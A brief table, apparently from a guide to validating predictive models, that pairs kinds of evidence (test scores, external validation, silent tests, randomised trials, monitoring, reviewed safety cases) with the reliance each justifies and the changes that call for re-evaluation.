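The evidence in this table has to come from the version in use. The last column gives the main reason to look again.

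| Evidence | Reliance it justifies | When to look again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score on an i.i.d. test | Expecting similar average accuracy on new cases from the same source | The source of the cases changes |
| Validation elsewhere, with labels and timing that match the intended use | Starting a local test | The new setting differs from those in the study |
| Stress test of a stated contract | Relying on that contract within the range tested | A retrained version arrives, or inputs fall outside that range |
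| List of inputs, explanation or study of inner workings | Choosing what to test, or rejecting a model that relies on an unsuitable cue | Tests on altered inputs contradict the explanation |
| Silent test at the place of use | Limited use in which staff make their own judgement first | Staff begin to act on the predictions |
| Randomised trial of decisions made with the predictor | Using it for those decisions in similar settings | Patients, staff or treatments change |
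| Monitoring with stated limits and responses | Continuing a use that earlier evidence already justified | A limit is crossed, or the predictions alter the recorded outcomes |
| Independently reviewed safety case | Releasing a general-purpose system under the stated access rules and safeguards | The system gains new abilities, tools or users |
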